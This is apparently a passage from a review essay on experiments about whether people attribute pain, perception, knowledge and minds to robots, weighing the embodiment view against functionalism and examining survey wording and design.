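What an explanation reveals about function probably matters more than either. Researchers can state the functions outright, as in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), where one group read that an AI named Corion "does not have moods or emotions". That tests how people react when they accept such a claim, not what they would conclude from a description of Corion's program. Gary's participants had to draw their own conclusions, and the fact they learned bore directly on whether Robovie remembered or planned anything. In contrast, most of Chen and colleagues' participants had probably heard of or used a chatbot that answers questions and keeps track of a conversation, and learning about next-word prediction from the video gave them no reason to doubt that it does these things. They might have reacted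 more strongly to learning that a chatbot had no record of anything they told it yesterday.

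## Bodies, materials and signs of agency

Jimmy is a machine on wheels whether its program is simple or complex. According to the philosopher Bryce Huebner, when Sytsma asked people why a simple robot couldn't feel pain, they tended to mention its physical features, such as being metal or non-biological. We would expect this on the embodiment view, which makes the right kind of body a condition for attributing feelings but not beliefs.

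People can be wrong about the reasons for their own judgements, though. Some also called the robot "mechanical", which could refer to how it works or to its materials. Experiments that change the robot's body are better evidence, as long as the change doesn't also affect what people think the robot's states do.

### Companies and an enchanted chair

Much of the early evidence for the embodiment view came from Knobe and Prinz's 2008 survey about Acme Corporation, which asked people how natural various sentences sounded. Sytsma and Machery report that five sentences about intentional states, such as beliefs and intentions, averaged between 5.2 and 6.6 out of 7, while five about phenomenal states, such as great joy and excruciating pain, averaged between 2.1 and 4.7. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people consider physical make-up as well as function when they attribute phenomenal states. Michael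 Bruno, Huebner and Hagop Sarkissian found a similar pattern in Hong Kong, although people there distinguished less sharply between groups and individuals than Americans did.

This conclusion assumes that people think a company could have states that do what joy or depression does in a person. Knobe and Prinz defended this assumption by imagining a department at Microsoft that monitored the company's cash flow. When too little money came in, the department would warn all the others, and they would stop work on their projects and reflect on their mistakes. The company would then be in a state with much the same causes and effects as depression.

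Sytsma and Machery replied that people who read about Acme are unlikely to imagine a department like this. Even if they did, they might think of depression more concretely, as something that makes a person cry or stay in bed, which no company can do however it organises its departments. Nobody had tested how abstractly people think about the role of depression, so the example can't show that readers thought Acme was functionally capable of depression.

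Another of Knobe and Prinz's experiments is a problem for the embodiment view. In the story, a sorceress gives a chair a mind, and the chair thinks, plans, makes requests and complains when people don't carry them out properly. When asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, participants answered 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.8 for Acme. Knobe and Prinz inferred that a body doesn't have to resemble a human one, and that people may specifically resist attributing feelings to agents made up of other agents. The second idea might explain the answers about Acme, but it can't explain why people deny that Jimmy feels pain.

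A functionalist can explain both results, since the chair behaves like an individual with wishes and frustrations and the company Acme does not. But the chair is also magical, and readers who accept that a sorceress can give furniture a mind may assume that this mind includes feelings. An enchanted company would be the obvious control, but Knobe and Prinz had not tested one.

Phelan, Arico and Nichols argue in *Thinking things and feeling things* (2013) that people's answers about the company Acme are really about its members. If they are right, companies are a poor test, because their members all have ordinary human bodies.

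### Swapping brains and bodies

Huebner's experiments, published in 2010, avoided this problem by using individuals. Each participant read about one being, which had either a human or a robot body and either a human brain or a computer processor. According to Knobe's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?* in Scientific American, participants learned that the robot acted exactly like a human being. They rated on a five-point scale whether the being had a simple belief, such as that triangles have three sides, and whether it had a feeling. The feeling was pain in an experiment with 95 people, and happiness at getting what it wanted in another with 109.

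Ratings of belief did not differ significantly between the four beings in either experiment, but ratings of feeling did. The next table compares the feeling ratings with those for a human body with a human brain.

| Being | Pain | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Human body, processor | lower (p = 0.014) | lower (p = 0.041) |
| Robot body, human brain | lower (p = 0.027) | no significant difference |
| Robot body, processor | lower (p < 0.001) | lower (p = 0.004) |

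Replacing either the brain or the body therefore made people less willing to say that the being felt pain, but it left them divided rather than sure that it did not. Of the 25 people who read about a human body with a processor, 11 agreed that it felt pain, 8 disagreed and 6 did neither. For a robot body with a human brain, 9 agreed, 7 disagreed and 7 did neither.

Knobe's summary in Scientific American is stronger than these results support. He wrote that participants were unwilling to say the robot felt happy, and that a human-looking body made people more likely to attribute phenomenal states even after controlling for whether the being had a brain or a processor. But answers about whether a robot with a processor felt happy were spread fairly evenly among agreement, disagreement and neither. In Huebner's separate comparisons, body shape significantly affected only ratings of pain, and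 only when the being had a human brain.

The embodiment view also implies that physical make-up affects judgements about feelings *more* than judgements about beliefs. Huebner found a significant effect on feelings and no significant effect on beliefs, but that does not establish that the effects differ. The interaction between the type of being and the type of mental state tests this directly, and it was not significant for pain (p = 0.130) or happiness (p = 0.159). Only about 25 people read about each being, so the experiments could easily have missed a real difference.

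### Robots that pass for babies

Huebner's participants each judged a single being, but McLaughlin and Rose (2018), in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, had the same people judge robots and living things side by side, and designed the two to behave alike. In their story, Kymoto, a Japanese company and the leading developer of AI, builds robot babies to give teenagers realistic practice in looking after a newborn. The robots contain steel and silicon chips instead of flesh and neurons. They cry if someone pinches them, crinkle their noses if a fly lands there and turn milk into waste that looks and smells like a real baby's. Someone could look after one for a whole day without realising that it wasn't human. Kymoto has also built robot koalas, praying mantises and Venus flytraps that look and behave like the real ones.

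McLaughlin and Rose recruited 100 people online and analysed the answers of the 81 who passed the comprehension questions. Participants read about pairs such as Jane, a normal two-week-old baby, and Jane-R, a robot that could be her identical twin. In one case, a bee stings both of them, and participants rated how strongly they agreed that each feels a sensation of pain, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"). They also rated sensations of itching from a fly on the nose, warmth from a day in the sun and pressure from someone pressing on an arm.

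Participants attributed far less sensation to the robots than to the living things. The partial eta squared was 0.757, which is not comparable with the figures for the robot Jarvis because here everyone judged both kinds of thing. A more intuitive measure is how consistently people rated living things higher. For each participant, let the gap be the average rating of the living things minus the average rating of the robots. The reported test statistic, *F* = 249.36, depends on these gaps as follows:

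> *F* = 81 × (mean gap / standard deviation of the gaps)²

The mean gap was therefore about 1.75 standard deviations above zero (√(249.36 / 81)). If the gaps were roughly normally distributed, about 96% of participants gave the living things higher ratings overall.

McLaughlin and Rose tested whether people who reflected more would treat the robots and the living things more alike. They repeated the study with 200 new participants, 170 of whom passed the comprehension questions, and added the reflection test that Sytsma and Machery had used with Jimmy. Participants who passed the reflection test tended to be less willing to attribute sensations to the robots. The difference was small and depended on which creature they were asked about (partial eta squared = 0.017). This is weak evidence that reflection widens the gap between robots and living things, and it does not support the idea that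 careless answers cause the gap.

### What the robot babies show

These results suggest that perceived sophistication is not enough for people to attribute sensations. The robot babies came from a leading company, worked far better than anyone had expected and could fool an attentive carer. By most standards they were much more advanced than Jimmy. McLaughlin and Rose also noticed in their graphs that more people attributed the sensations to a Venus flytrap than to a robot baby, although they did not test this difference. A flytrap does very little and is not sophisticated technology. McLaughlin and Rose suggest that people consider its materials more similar to ours than a robot baby's.

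Sophistication could still have some effect. Every robot in the story came from the same successful company, so we can't tell whether participants would have rated robots built in a garage even lower.

Outward behaviour isn't enough either. McLaughlin and Rose mainly targeted the claim that, given the laws of nature, any two beings with the same dispositions to behave must be alike in phenomenal consciousness. Most participants evidently disagreed, or didn't believe the story. About 22% said the story was impossible, and they may have doubted that the robots would behave like babies. But that group is too small to explain such a consistent gap.

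Two things can behave alike without having internal states that play the same functional roles. When a bee stings Jane, the sting causes pain, which upsets her and makes her cry. In Jane-R, a sensor might set off the crying directly, with no state in between that plays the role of pain or distress. Readers had some reason to suspect this, because they read that Kymoto built the robots to imitate babies and that the robots' internal structure is very different. Someone who judged only by functional role could therefore accept that Jane-R cries exactly as Jane does and still deny that it feels the sting.

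McLaughlin and Rose recognise this possibility. They explain that functionalism, unlike behaviourism, allows a difference in feeling without a difference in behaviour, and they leave to later research whether people think materials matter apart from functional organisation. Their manipulation check couldn't settle this question because they asked whether the robot and the living thing differed in "material composition and internal structure". Nearly everyone agreed that they did (89% by the published count, 97.5% by the published percentage), but participants could have been thinking of the materials or the structure.

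The study also included no questions about beliefs or other intentional states, so it can't show whether people apply a special requirement to feelings, as the embodiment view holds, or just have a low opinion of silicon minds in general.

### Bodies as clues to function

In 2009 Sytsma and Machery called on researchers to compare agents with functionally equivalent descriptions, and evidence for the embodiment view has to meet the same standard. If people deny that a robot feels pain because they think nothing inside it does what pain does, its body may have influenced them only as a clue to how it works inside.

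Phelan's *Attribution functionalism* (*Mind & Language*) argues that the main experiments on embodiment fail to meet the standard. In two studies, Phelan found that the versions with more suitable bodies also suggested richer functions than the comparison versions. Given this difference, he concludes, little compelling evidence remains against attribution functionalism, even for phenomenal states.

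This theory allows bodies to have a large effect on what people say. Learning that a robot has a human brain might make readers assume that an injury would upset it, distract it and make it more careful in future. They could then conclude from those assumed functions that it feels pain. The theory rules out any further effect of the brain once readers have decided what the robot's states do.

The functional explanation could apply to Huebner's experiments. Participants who learned that a robot acted exactly like a human could still assume that its processor recorded damage without the robot being troubled by it. They would have had little reason to doubt that the robot believed triangles have three sides, since a processor can store that fact. The functional explanation therefore predicts much the same pattern as the embodiment view.

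However, people might respond to both the functions and the flesh, so an imbalance in assumed functions removes a reason for accepting the embodiment view but provides no direct evidence against it. Participants might also report fewer functions for the robot because they have already judged that it has no feelings. Someone convinced that metal can't feel pain, for example, will probably also deny that a robot would dread its next electric shock, since dread of pain makes little sense without pain. To rule this out, researchers would have to change what people believe about the functions and see whether their answers about pain change too.

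### Aliens in pain

Johnson (2023), in *Do you believe that aliens feel pain?*, proposed that when judging whether something has feelings, people consider both whether it has the right kind of physical composition and whether it shows appropriate functional and behavioural cues. The idea came from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who thought we believe other people have feelings because their bodies resemble ours and because they behave as we do when we feel something.

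Johnson asked four groups of participants to read about an encounter between a human and an alien, and a fifth to read about a similar encounter between two humans. They rated on a seven-point scale how likely it was that the alien had a certain belief and that it could feel pain. Participants were more willing to attribute pain to the alien when its description included appropriate functional and behavioural cues, and more willing still when it also included humanoid features. Attributions of belief depended mainly on the functional and behavioural cues.

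This is better evidence for a separate effect of bodies than the robot babies are, because the humanoid features were added to cues about function. Belief is also a useful comparison because, if a humanoid body had merely made the alien seem more capable in general, participants should have become more confident that it had the belief as well.

A functionalist could reply that a humanoid body suggests functions that matter particularly for pain. An alien with a face can grimace, and one with arms and legs can nurse an injury, but neither ability has much to do with whether it holds a belief. Participants were also asked whether the alien *had* the belief, but only whether it *could* have pain. Whether it has a particular belief depends largely on what it has noticed, while its capacity for pain depends more on what kind of creature it is. This difference alone might make the body more relevant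 to pain.

The study is weaker evidence about robots, because people normally think of aliens as living things whatever their shape. Johnson's finding suggests that looking human helps. It doesn't show that a humanoid robot would get the same benefit, or that people would attribute pain to a robot made of living tissue if it looked like Jimmy.

### Fast impressions and slower judgements

According to the agency model, proposed by Adam Arico, Brian Fiala, Rob Goldberg and Shaun Nichols in 2011, people begin attributing mental states before considering functions or materials in any detail. Simple features such as eyes, distinctive movement and interactive behaviour make people classify something as an agent quickly and automatically. They are then inclined to attribute many mental states to it, including beliefs and pain. A slower, more deliberate process can endorse or override this inclination.

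The robot Jimmy should trigger the fast process, because it responds to instructions and moves about with an apparent goal. People should therefore feel some inclination to say that Jimmy feels pain, yet they mostly deny it. Fiala, Arico and Nichols explain this by noting that survey participants have time to think. Everyone in our culture has heard that robots can't feel pain or emotion, and on reflection the participants apply this to Jimmy.

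But people still say that Jimmy sees colours. According to Sytsma, Fiala, Arico and Nichols expected reflection to make people resist attributing mental states to robots in general, and they offered participants alternatives such as "detected" to check whether people really meant that Jimmy saw anything. Sytsma objects that the common belief about robots is only that they lack pain and emotion, so someone who holds it has no particular reason to deny that a robot can see.

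In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) gave Jimmy a face in one version of their description, because a face is another feature that is supposed to trigger the fast process. Some participants read that Jimmy had a face with changing expressions on a computer monitor, and others read a version without the face. In both cases, according to Sytsma, people tended to say that Jimmy saw blue and to deny that it felt pain.

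A face is therefore not enough to persuade most people that a simple robot feels pain when they have time to consider the question. This doesn't refute the agency model, since reflection could have overridden the effect of the face as well. But it illustrates how hard the model is to test with ordinary surveys, because attributions of pain can be explained by the fast process and denials by the slow one. The model makes a riskier prediction when people have to answer within a couple of seconds, which is that they should be more inclined to say that Jimmy feels pain if it has a face.

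McLaughlin and Rose suggest how the agency model could fit with the embodiment view. What people believe about a robot's materials might stop them from attributing feelings to it, but not from attributing beliefs and intentions. On this account, a lifelike face prompts people to start attributing feelings, and the thought of steel and silicon interrupts them. Their more reflective participants gave robots slightly lower ratings, which is consistent with this account, although nobody in the study had to answer quickly. A functionalist could accept the same account but hold that the interruption comes from thinking about what silicon chips do.

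### Robots with and without eyes

Reading about a face on a monitor may have less effect than seeing one. *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in which Jari Hietanen, Samuli Linnunsalo and Dennis Küster used pictures instead. They used AI to generate 48 realistic images of humanoid robots, showing each robot once with eyes and once without. Two hundred adults each saw 24 images and rated the robots from 1 to 9 on questions about agency and experience, such as whether the robot could act with self-control or feel fear.

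Robots with eyes received higher ratings for both. The agency model predicts this, because on that model eyes incline people to attribute mental states of every kind. The embodiment view explains it less well, since a robot with eyes is still made of the same artificial materials. The result doesn't contradict the findings about Jimmy's face, because eyes could raise the average rating of a robot's capacity for fear without convincing most people that it can feel fear.

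In the second experiment, another 100 adults sorted pictures and words as quickly as they could. One group sorted words related to agency, such as "planful" and "mindless", and the other sorted words related to experience, such as "sensitive" and "unfeeling". Their response speeds indicated that they associated eyes with both agency and experience. Dolan reports that the researchers took this as a sign that the effect occurs before people have time to think.

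This is closer to what the agency model describes than an untimed survey is. But people can quickly associate a picture with a word without judging whether the robot has a mind. A realistic humanoid with a blank space where its eyes should be looks strange, and people may connect it with "mindless" and "unfeeling" simply because the words and the picture are both unpleasant.

Eyes also suggest functions. People see with them, and their direction shows what someone is attending to, so a robot with eyes seems able to notice things that an eyeless robot would miss. That could explain the higher ratings for agency without any automatic process, although it is less clear why being able to see should make a robot seem more capable of fear. Perceived sophistication may also have contributed, since a robot without eyes could look unfinished. The researchers suggested sophistication as a reason why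 robots with screens for faces received slightly higher ratings than those with physical humanoid faces. People may associate screens with advanced technology, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

### From machine to human

Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in *Seeing Minds in Others*, tested whether attributions of mind rise steadily as a robot's face becomes more human, as they would if every humanlike feature strengthened the impression of a mind. They used a series of computer-blended faces that changed in steps of 10% from a mechanical-looking robot called EDDIE to a more humanoid robot head, and then in the same steps to a photograph of a person. The 160 online participants rated from 1 to 7 how much each face looked alive and looked as if it had a mind. They also rated whether the agent would feel pain if it fell on hard ground, liked to spend time with friends and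 would be interesting to talk to.

The ratings did not rise steadily. They were best described by two straight lines, one flat and one sloping upwards:

> rating = *a*, from the mechanical robot to the humanoid robot
>
> rating = *a* + *bh*, from the humanoid robot to the human

Here *h* is the proportion of the human photograph in the blend, and *b* is the rate at which ratings rose with *h*. Making the mechanical robot look more humanoid had no detectable effect on ratings, but adding human features to the humanoid robot raised them. Martini and colleagues concluded that people have to classify something as having a mind before further humanlike features make much difference.

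The flat part of the series is a problem for the idea that a robot only needs to look more advanced to be seen as having a mind. A humanoid head probably seems more sophisticated than a mechanical one, although the researchers did not ask about this. The flat part also suggests a limit on the agency model, since a more humanlike arrangement of features had no effect as long as the face was clearly a robot's. Eyes did make a difference in the later experiments, but perhaps only because the researchers removed them altogether.

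The embodiment view explains the rise in ratings, because it starts where the blends begin to show human skin. But ratings of conversation and friendship followed the same general pattern as ratings of pain, although the embodiment view gives bodies a special role only in judgements about phenomenal states. The faces near the end of the series also look like people, and anyone who takes one for a person will assume that it can do everything a person can. The photographs therefore change viewers' beliefs about function as well as the skin they see.

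## What people mean when they say a machine sees, knows or feels

A driver may say that the satnav thinks the car is in a field without believing that a satnav has thoughts. Participants in experiments may sometimes talk about robots in the same way. If so, a humanlike face or a famous builder could raise their ratings by making mental words sound more natural, without changing their opinion of the machine's mind.

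Researchers have argued about this possibility most fully over what people mean when they agree that the robot Jimmy sees red.

### Seeing or detecting

The philosophers Fiala, Arico and Nichols suspected that people said Jimmy saw red because they had no better word. Jimmy must have detected the colours somehow, because it moved the right box. But the original question offered only the verb "see", so answering no might have seemed to deny that Jimmy had detected them at all. People could have said yes without thinking that Jimmy had any visual experience.

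In *You, Robot* (2014), Fiala, Arico and Nichols therefore offered a choice of words. Participants read about either Jimmy or Timmy, the human undergraduate, moving a green box. They then ticked every statement that seemed right to them, from a list that always had the same order:

- Jimmy detected green.
- Jimmy saw green.
- Jimmy located the green box.
- Jimmy identified the green box.
- Jimmy moved the red box.

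The last statement was there to catch careless readers. Among the 53 people who didn't tick it, 28% of those who read about Jimmy said that the robot saw green (7 of 25), compared with 57% for Timmy (16 of 28). Fiala, Arico and Nichols concluded that the original question had inflated agreement. Question wording may also inflate agreement that robots know things. Thellman and Ziemke (2019) report in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* that participants who could say either that a robot "identified" a box's location or that it "knew" the location preferred "identified" to the mental term.

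Sytsma had two reasons to doubt that the original participants had lacked a better word. The participants answered on a seven-point scale, so they could have expressed reservations by choosing a number near the middle. They also explained their answers, and few wrote that they meant only that Jimmy processed information.

Timmy is a normal human who sorts boxes by colour, yet only 57% of participants said that he saw green and only 50% said that he detected it. Something about the list apparently discouraged people from ticking these statements, whether they were reading about a robot or a human.

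### Four changes to the list

Sytsma looked for the cause in four new studies, keeping most of the earlier changes as he added new ones.

Sytsma began with the sample. Fiala, Arico and Nichols had tested few people and had not excluded philosophers, who in the original experiment had tended to deny that Jimmy saw red. Sytsma recruited 90 native English speakers with little or no training in philosophy. He kept the wording and order of the statements but changed the colour to blue and added a second attention check. This time 42% said that Jimmy saw blue.

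In the original list, Jimmy saw or detected "green" but located and identified "the green box". People may find it odd to talk about seeing a colour instead of a coloured thing, especially when the other statements mention the thing. Sytsma next made all the statements about the box, and just over half of the participants now agreed that Jimmy saw it.

The third study changed the order of the statements, because people who think "saw" and "detected" mean the same might tick whichever comes first and skip the other, particularly if they suspect that one statement must be wrong. Sytsma moved "saw" to first place and "detected" to fourth. The majority who chose "saw" grew, and did not differ significantly from the proportion who chose "detected".

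Finally, at Nichols's suggestion, Sytsma removed "detected". A clear majority still said that Jimmy saw the box, although they could have chosen "located" or "identified" instead.

The percentages for the last three studies in this table follow from Sytsma's test statistics, which leave two possibilities for the third:

| Study | Participants | Agreed that Jimmy saw |
|---|---|---|
| Fiala, Arico and Nichols | 53 | 28% |
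| New sample | 90 | 42% |
| All statements about the box | 100 | 55% |
| "Saw" first, "detected" fourth | 85 | 57% or 64% |
| No "detected" | 127 | 69% |

The figure of 28% evidently depended heavily on how Fiala, Arico and Nichols constructed their list. The third study is the best evidence against their explanation, because most people said that Jimmy saw the box even when they could have said that it detected the box. The fourth adds less because, without "detected" as an option, some participants may again have chosen "saw" as the nearest available word, which was the original objection.

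It is less clear which change mattered. On these figures, the rise from 42% to 69% is statistically significant, but no single step is. Sytsma also tested the versions one after another, each on a new group, instead of assigning people to them at random, so differences between the groups may have contributed.

The second change also altered what participants were agreeing to, because seeing a red box is not quite the same as seeing red, the philosophers' example of a phenomenal state. Someone could think that Jimmy sees the box, in that its camera detects it, and still doubt that Jimmy experiences the box's colour. In the only one of Sytsma's studies that asked about seeing blue, most participants did not agree.

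In that study, Sytsma's participants were more willing than before to say that Jimmy saw blue, but also more willing to say that Timmy did (67.5%), so the gap between the robot and the human shrank only from 29 points to 25.5. A badly designed list may have made people less willing to say that either one saw blue, but it doesn't explain why they were more reluctant to say it of the robot.

Even if a large majority said that Jimmy "saw" the box, we would not know what they meant by it. Sytsma has argued that people treat "see" and "detect" as synonyms in this context. If they do, they could be speaking literally and mean only that Jimmy's camera and program had picked out the box. This is not a problem for Sytsma, who doubts that ordinary people share the philosophers' concept of a phenomenal state, but it is a problem for anyone studying the effects of different cues. If a description of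 a better camera made more people agree that Jimmy sees, they might only have become more confident that the camera works.

### "Knew" in quotation marks

Stuart and Kneer used scare quotes to test whether people mean it literally when they say that a robot knows something. In their fertiliser experiment, Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. Participants saw the story a second time and rated four statements from 1 to 7: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it, that he had information that he would, and that he was aware that he would. Scare quotes usually signal that a word is not quite right. So if people credit robots with knowledge only figuratively, they should prefer "knew" in quotation marks, or the more cautious "had information", more strongly for the robot than for the human.

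Stuart and Kneer considered two explanations of why people blame robots. People might mean what they say about the robot's knowledge, or they might blame the robot without really thinking that it knows anything. In the second case, they should prefer weaker wording when it is available. Participants showed no such preference. The wording made a small difference to the ratings overall (partial eta squared = 0.015), but this difference did not vary significantly between the human, the company and the robot (p = 0.39). Stuart and Kneer concluded that the results supported the first explanation.

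This conclusion is too strong, because the story told participants whether Jarvis knew. Someone who agrees that the robot knew may just be remembering the story correctly. Participants also didn't have to choose between the statements. Anyone who knows something also has information about it, so agreeing with the weaker statement doesn't withdraw the stronger one.

The company also received similar ratings, which is another reason for caution. People who say that a company knows something may be thinking of its members, as Phelan, Arico and Nichols suggested, so the same rating can mean different things for different agents. Similar ratings for the robot and the human therefore don't show by themselves that people literally attribute knowledge to robots.

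What people say about a robot's knowledge may also depend on whom they want to blame. When participants read that Jarvis knew about the pollution and that people fell seriously ill, they rated the robot's knowledge lower than the human's (p = 0.027). When nobody fell ill, there was no significant difference (p = 0.91). Stuart and Kneer suggest that people play down a robot's knowledge after a disaster because they want a human to take responsibility. The overall analysis found no significant interaction between agent and outcome, so the pattern could be due to chance. If it is real, some participants used "knew" partly to accuse Jarvis, since the outcome made no difference to what Jarvis had known beforehand.

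### From capacities to a mind

Researchers can also ask people directly whether a robot has a mind, and the answers can differ from how people otherwise talk about the robot. Stuart and Kneer describe experiments in which Jaime Banks gave people standard tests of how they interpret others' behaviour. People attributed mental states equally to a robot and a human that gave the same social cues, but about 60% said no when Banks asked whether the robot had a mind.

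In *It feels, therefore it is*, Koban and Banks (2023) reanalysed six studies with 967 participants to examine how people's ratings of a robot's mental capacities relate to whether they say it has a mind. The participants had met or watched videos of Ray, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden person. Depending on the study, Ray took tests of social understanding, played games or behaved in morally questionable ways. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Ray had each of 20 mental capacities, and answered yes or no to whether it had a mind.

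Koban and Banks sorted the capacities into three groups. Reality interaction covers perceiving the world and acting in it, affective capacity covers feelings, and social-moral capacity includes telling right from wrong. For each study, they fitted a model of the form:

> log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b*₁*R* + *b*₂*F* + *b*₃*S*

Here *p* is the probability that a participant says Ray has a mind, and *R*, *F* and *S* are that participant's average ratings for reality interaction, feelings and social-moral capacity. The odds of a yes are *p*/(1 − *p*). Rating feelings one point higher, with the other ratings unchanged, multiplies the odds by e to the power of *b*₂, which is called the odds ratio.

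Across the six studies, the odds ratio was 1.76 for feelings and 1.40 for reality interaction. For social-moral capacity it was 1.08, which was not significantly different from 1, the value for no relationship. If one person had a 50% chance of saying yes, someone who rated Ray one point higher on feelings would have about a 64% chance, and someone who rated Ray one point higher on reality interaction would have about a 58% chance.

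In five of the studies, between 38% and 56% of participants said Ray had a mind. For the sixth, Koban and Banks list 70%, but their regression results make sense only if they accidentally swapped the yes and no columns, which would make the figure 30%. Either way, about half of all participants said yes.

The average ratings for reality interaction were above the midpoint in every study, ranging from 4.59 to 5.53. Many participants must therefore have agreed that Ray could perceive and act but denied that it had a mind. Someone who says a robot sees a box won't necessarily say the robot has a mind. The average ratings for feelings were below the midpoint in every study, so some of the people who said Ray had a mind probably doubted that it felt anything. People who gave higher ratings for feelings were more likely to say Ray had a mind, but they didn't seem to treat feelings as a requirement.

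Koban and Banks suggest that feelings matter most because people already expect robots to sense and reason, so a robot that seems to feel is more surprising. But participants answered both kinds of question after seeing Ray, and the researchers acknowledge that the influence could run the other way. Someone who quickly decided that Ray had a mind might have given it higher ratings for feelings to match. We therefore can't tell from the analysis whether persuading people that a robot has feelings would also persuade them that it has a mind.

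### Attribution without belief

Thellman and Ziemke distinguish which mental states people attribute to robots from whether people think robots really have minds. This distinction could explain why people describe a robot in mental terms and then deny that it has a mind. When Donald Duck chases two chipmunks who are stealing his popcorn, we explain the chase by his anger, although we know a cartoon has no mental states. People might explain a robot's behaviour in the same way without taking any view about whether its mental states are real. Thellman and Ziemke therefore think it is a mistake to study attribution by asking people directly, because they may think they are being asked whether the robot's mental states are real.

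Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness*, argues that attribution without belief is harder to make sense of than this suggests:

1. To attribute a mental state to a robot is to believe that the robot is in that state.
2. To be committed to the reality of the state is also to believe that the robot is in it.
3. So nobody can attribute a mental state to a robot without being committed to its reality.

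Datteri defends the first premise by ruling out other accounts of attribution. Attributing a mental state to a robot can't consist in saying that the robot has it, because people can attribute mental states silently. It can't consist in behaving in a particular way either, because someone who thinks a robot wants to kill him may run away or may stand still and say nothing. In both cases, his beliefs seem to be what makes it true that he attributes this desire to the robot.

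Experimenters can avoid the conclusion by using "attribution" to mean what people say or agree to, as they often do. Datteri accepts that someone can say "This robot believes that it's raining" without thinking that the robot has a mind. The two sides therefore agree that people can use mental words without holding the corresponding beliefs, and disagree mainly about whether to call this attribution.

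Datteri's argument is still useful, because it raises the question of what people who talk this way do believe. He describes several possibilities, which we can apply to people who say that Jimmy saw red:

- Realists believe that Jimmy really saw red.
- Reductionists believe that something non-mental, such as the camera's response to light, makes the statement true.
- Fictionalists believe that Jimmy saw red only within a story, as Donald Duck is angry only in the cartoon.
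- Instrumentalists don't have to believe it at all. They choose to treat Jimmy as if it saw red because this helps them predict what it will do.

Fiala, Arico and Nichols suspected, in effect, that many participants were reductionists or thought that "saw" was false but close enough. Sytsma's studies make it less likely that people were settling for an inaccurate word, but they don't distinguish reductionists from realists, because both would tick "saw" wherever it came on the list.

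### Asking what people believe

Datteri later worked with Thellman and Ziemke to ask people about their beliefs directly. In a pilot study reported in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) asked 66 Swedish speakers to choose the statement that best matched their view: that today's robots have thoughts and intentions, that today's robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions, or that they didn't know. Participants then answered a similar question about whether robots, including future ones, can have thoughts and intentions in principle.

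| View | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| They have, or can have, thoughts and intentions | 4.5% | 18.2% |
| Don't know | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| They don't, or can't | 71.2% | 51.5% |

About a quarter of participants were undecided about today's robots, so a yes-or-no question like the one about Ray probably forces some people to express an opinion they don't have. This alone can't explain why about half of Koban and Banks's participants said that Ray had a mind while only 3 of these 66 people thought that today's robots have thoughts. Ray was also a particular robot that people had just watched, and a human was secretly controlling it. The wording of the statements may have contributed too. Only the denial about today's robots included the word "genuine", so someone who thinks that robots have thoughts of a sort could easily have chosen that denial.

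Thellman and colleagues also looked for signs that participants had adopted their views only for the sake of the discussion. They drew on a distinction between belief, which people can't simply choose, and acceptance, which is a decision to treat something as true for some purpose and should be easier to change. After rating 15 claims about thinking, such as that it requires a nervous system, 60 of the 66 participants kept their original view of robots in principle. This fits the idea that these were beliefs, but the exercise was short and may have given participants little reason to reconsider.

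### Changing words or changing minds

Perceived sophistication and functional role could affect what people say and what they believe in different ways. Learning that a robot came from a leading laboratory might make it seem natural to say that it "understands" instructions, since people often talk about advanced technology this way. They might still think it has no mental states. An account of how damage disrupts the robot's work, changes its priorities and makes it more cautious might instead persuade them that it really has something like pain.

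The reverse is also possible. Functional descriptions often contain verbs like "recognises" and "remembers", and participants can repeat these without changing their view of the robot, just as they could agree that Jarvis knew something after they had read that he did. Such repetition might explain part of the difference that Wallkötter and colleagues found when they described the robot NAO in more or less mental language. A sophistication cue supplies fewer mental words to repeat, but it might convince someone that engineers have built a machine with a mind.

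The pilot study gives weak evidence that sophistication can affect belief in robot minds. Participants were more open to robots having minds when they considered what might be possible in the future, although nobody had described what those robots' states would do. They were presumably imagining more advanced machines, but they may also have imagined ones with richer functions or different materials. Some of those who thought robots could have thoughts mentioned that science might reproduce the biological mechanisms of thinking. The question had also changed from what robots have to what they can have, and people can accept that a thinking robot is possible without expecting a more advanced one to think.

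## Study designs that separate sophistication from role

Readers of a vignette infer things about a robot that the experimenter didn't write. Naming a leading laboratory as its maker suggests functions that the story never mentions, and listing its functions makes the robot sound advanced. To separate the effects of perceived sophistication and functional role, researchers therefore have to find out how much each description changed readers' beliefs about both, and how much each belief changed their judgements about whether the robot has a mind.

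### Why readers fill the gaps

Readers often have good reason to infer things a story doesn't state. For example, a reader might think that 60% of robots from leading laboratories keep a record of damage, compared with 10% of students' robots (both figures are invented). If one story describes a leading laboratory's robot and another describes a student's, this reader should judge the first robot more likely to keep such a record, even if neither story mentions damage.

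Readers also know that someone wrote the story for a purpose. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that listeners expect a speaker's remarks to be relevant, and use this expectation to infer what the speaker has left unsaid. When a short story names a robot's famous builder and ends with a question about pain, readers may infer that the builder is relevant to the answer, even if they know nothing about the laboratory's other robots.

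### Information equivalence

Random assignment lets researchers interpret differences between groups as effects of what the groups read, plus some random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains. They can therefore establish that the words "leading laboratory" changed people's answers, but not which belief was responsible.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, defined the extra condition that researchers need. Two versions of a story are information equivalent if they leave readers with the same beliefs about everything relevant except the factor under study. To test the effect of sophistication, let *Z* be 1 for the story about an advanced robot and 0 for the story about a simple one. If *B*ᵢ is what reader *i* believes about the roles of the robot's states, information equivalence requires that:

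> *B*ᵢ(*Z* = 1) = *B*ᵢ(*Z* = 0) for every reader *i*

This comparison assumes that each participant would believe the same things about the agent's functional roles whichever version they read. If some would not, the difference in answers may not reflect the effect of perceived sophistication.

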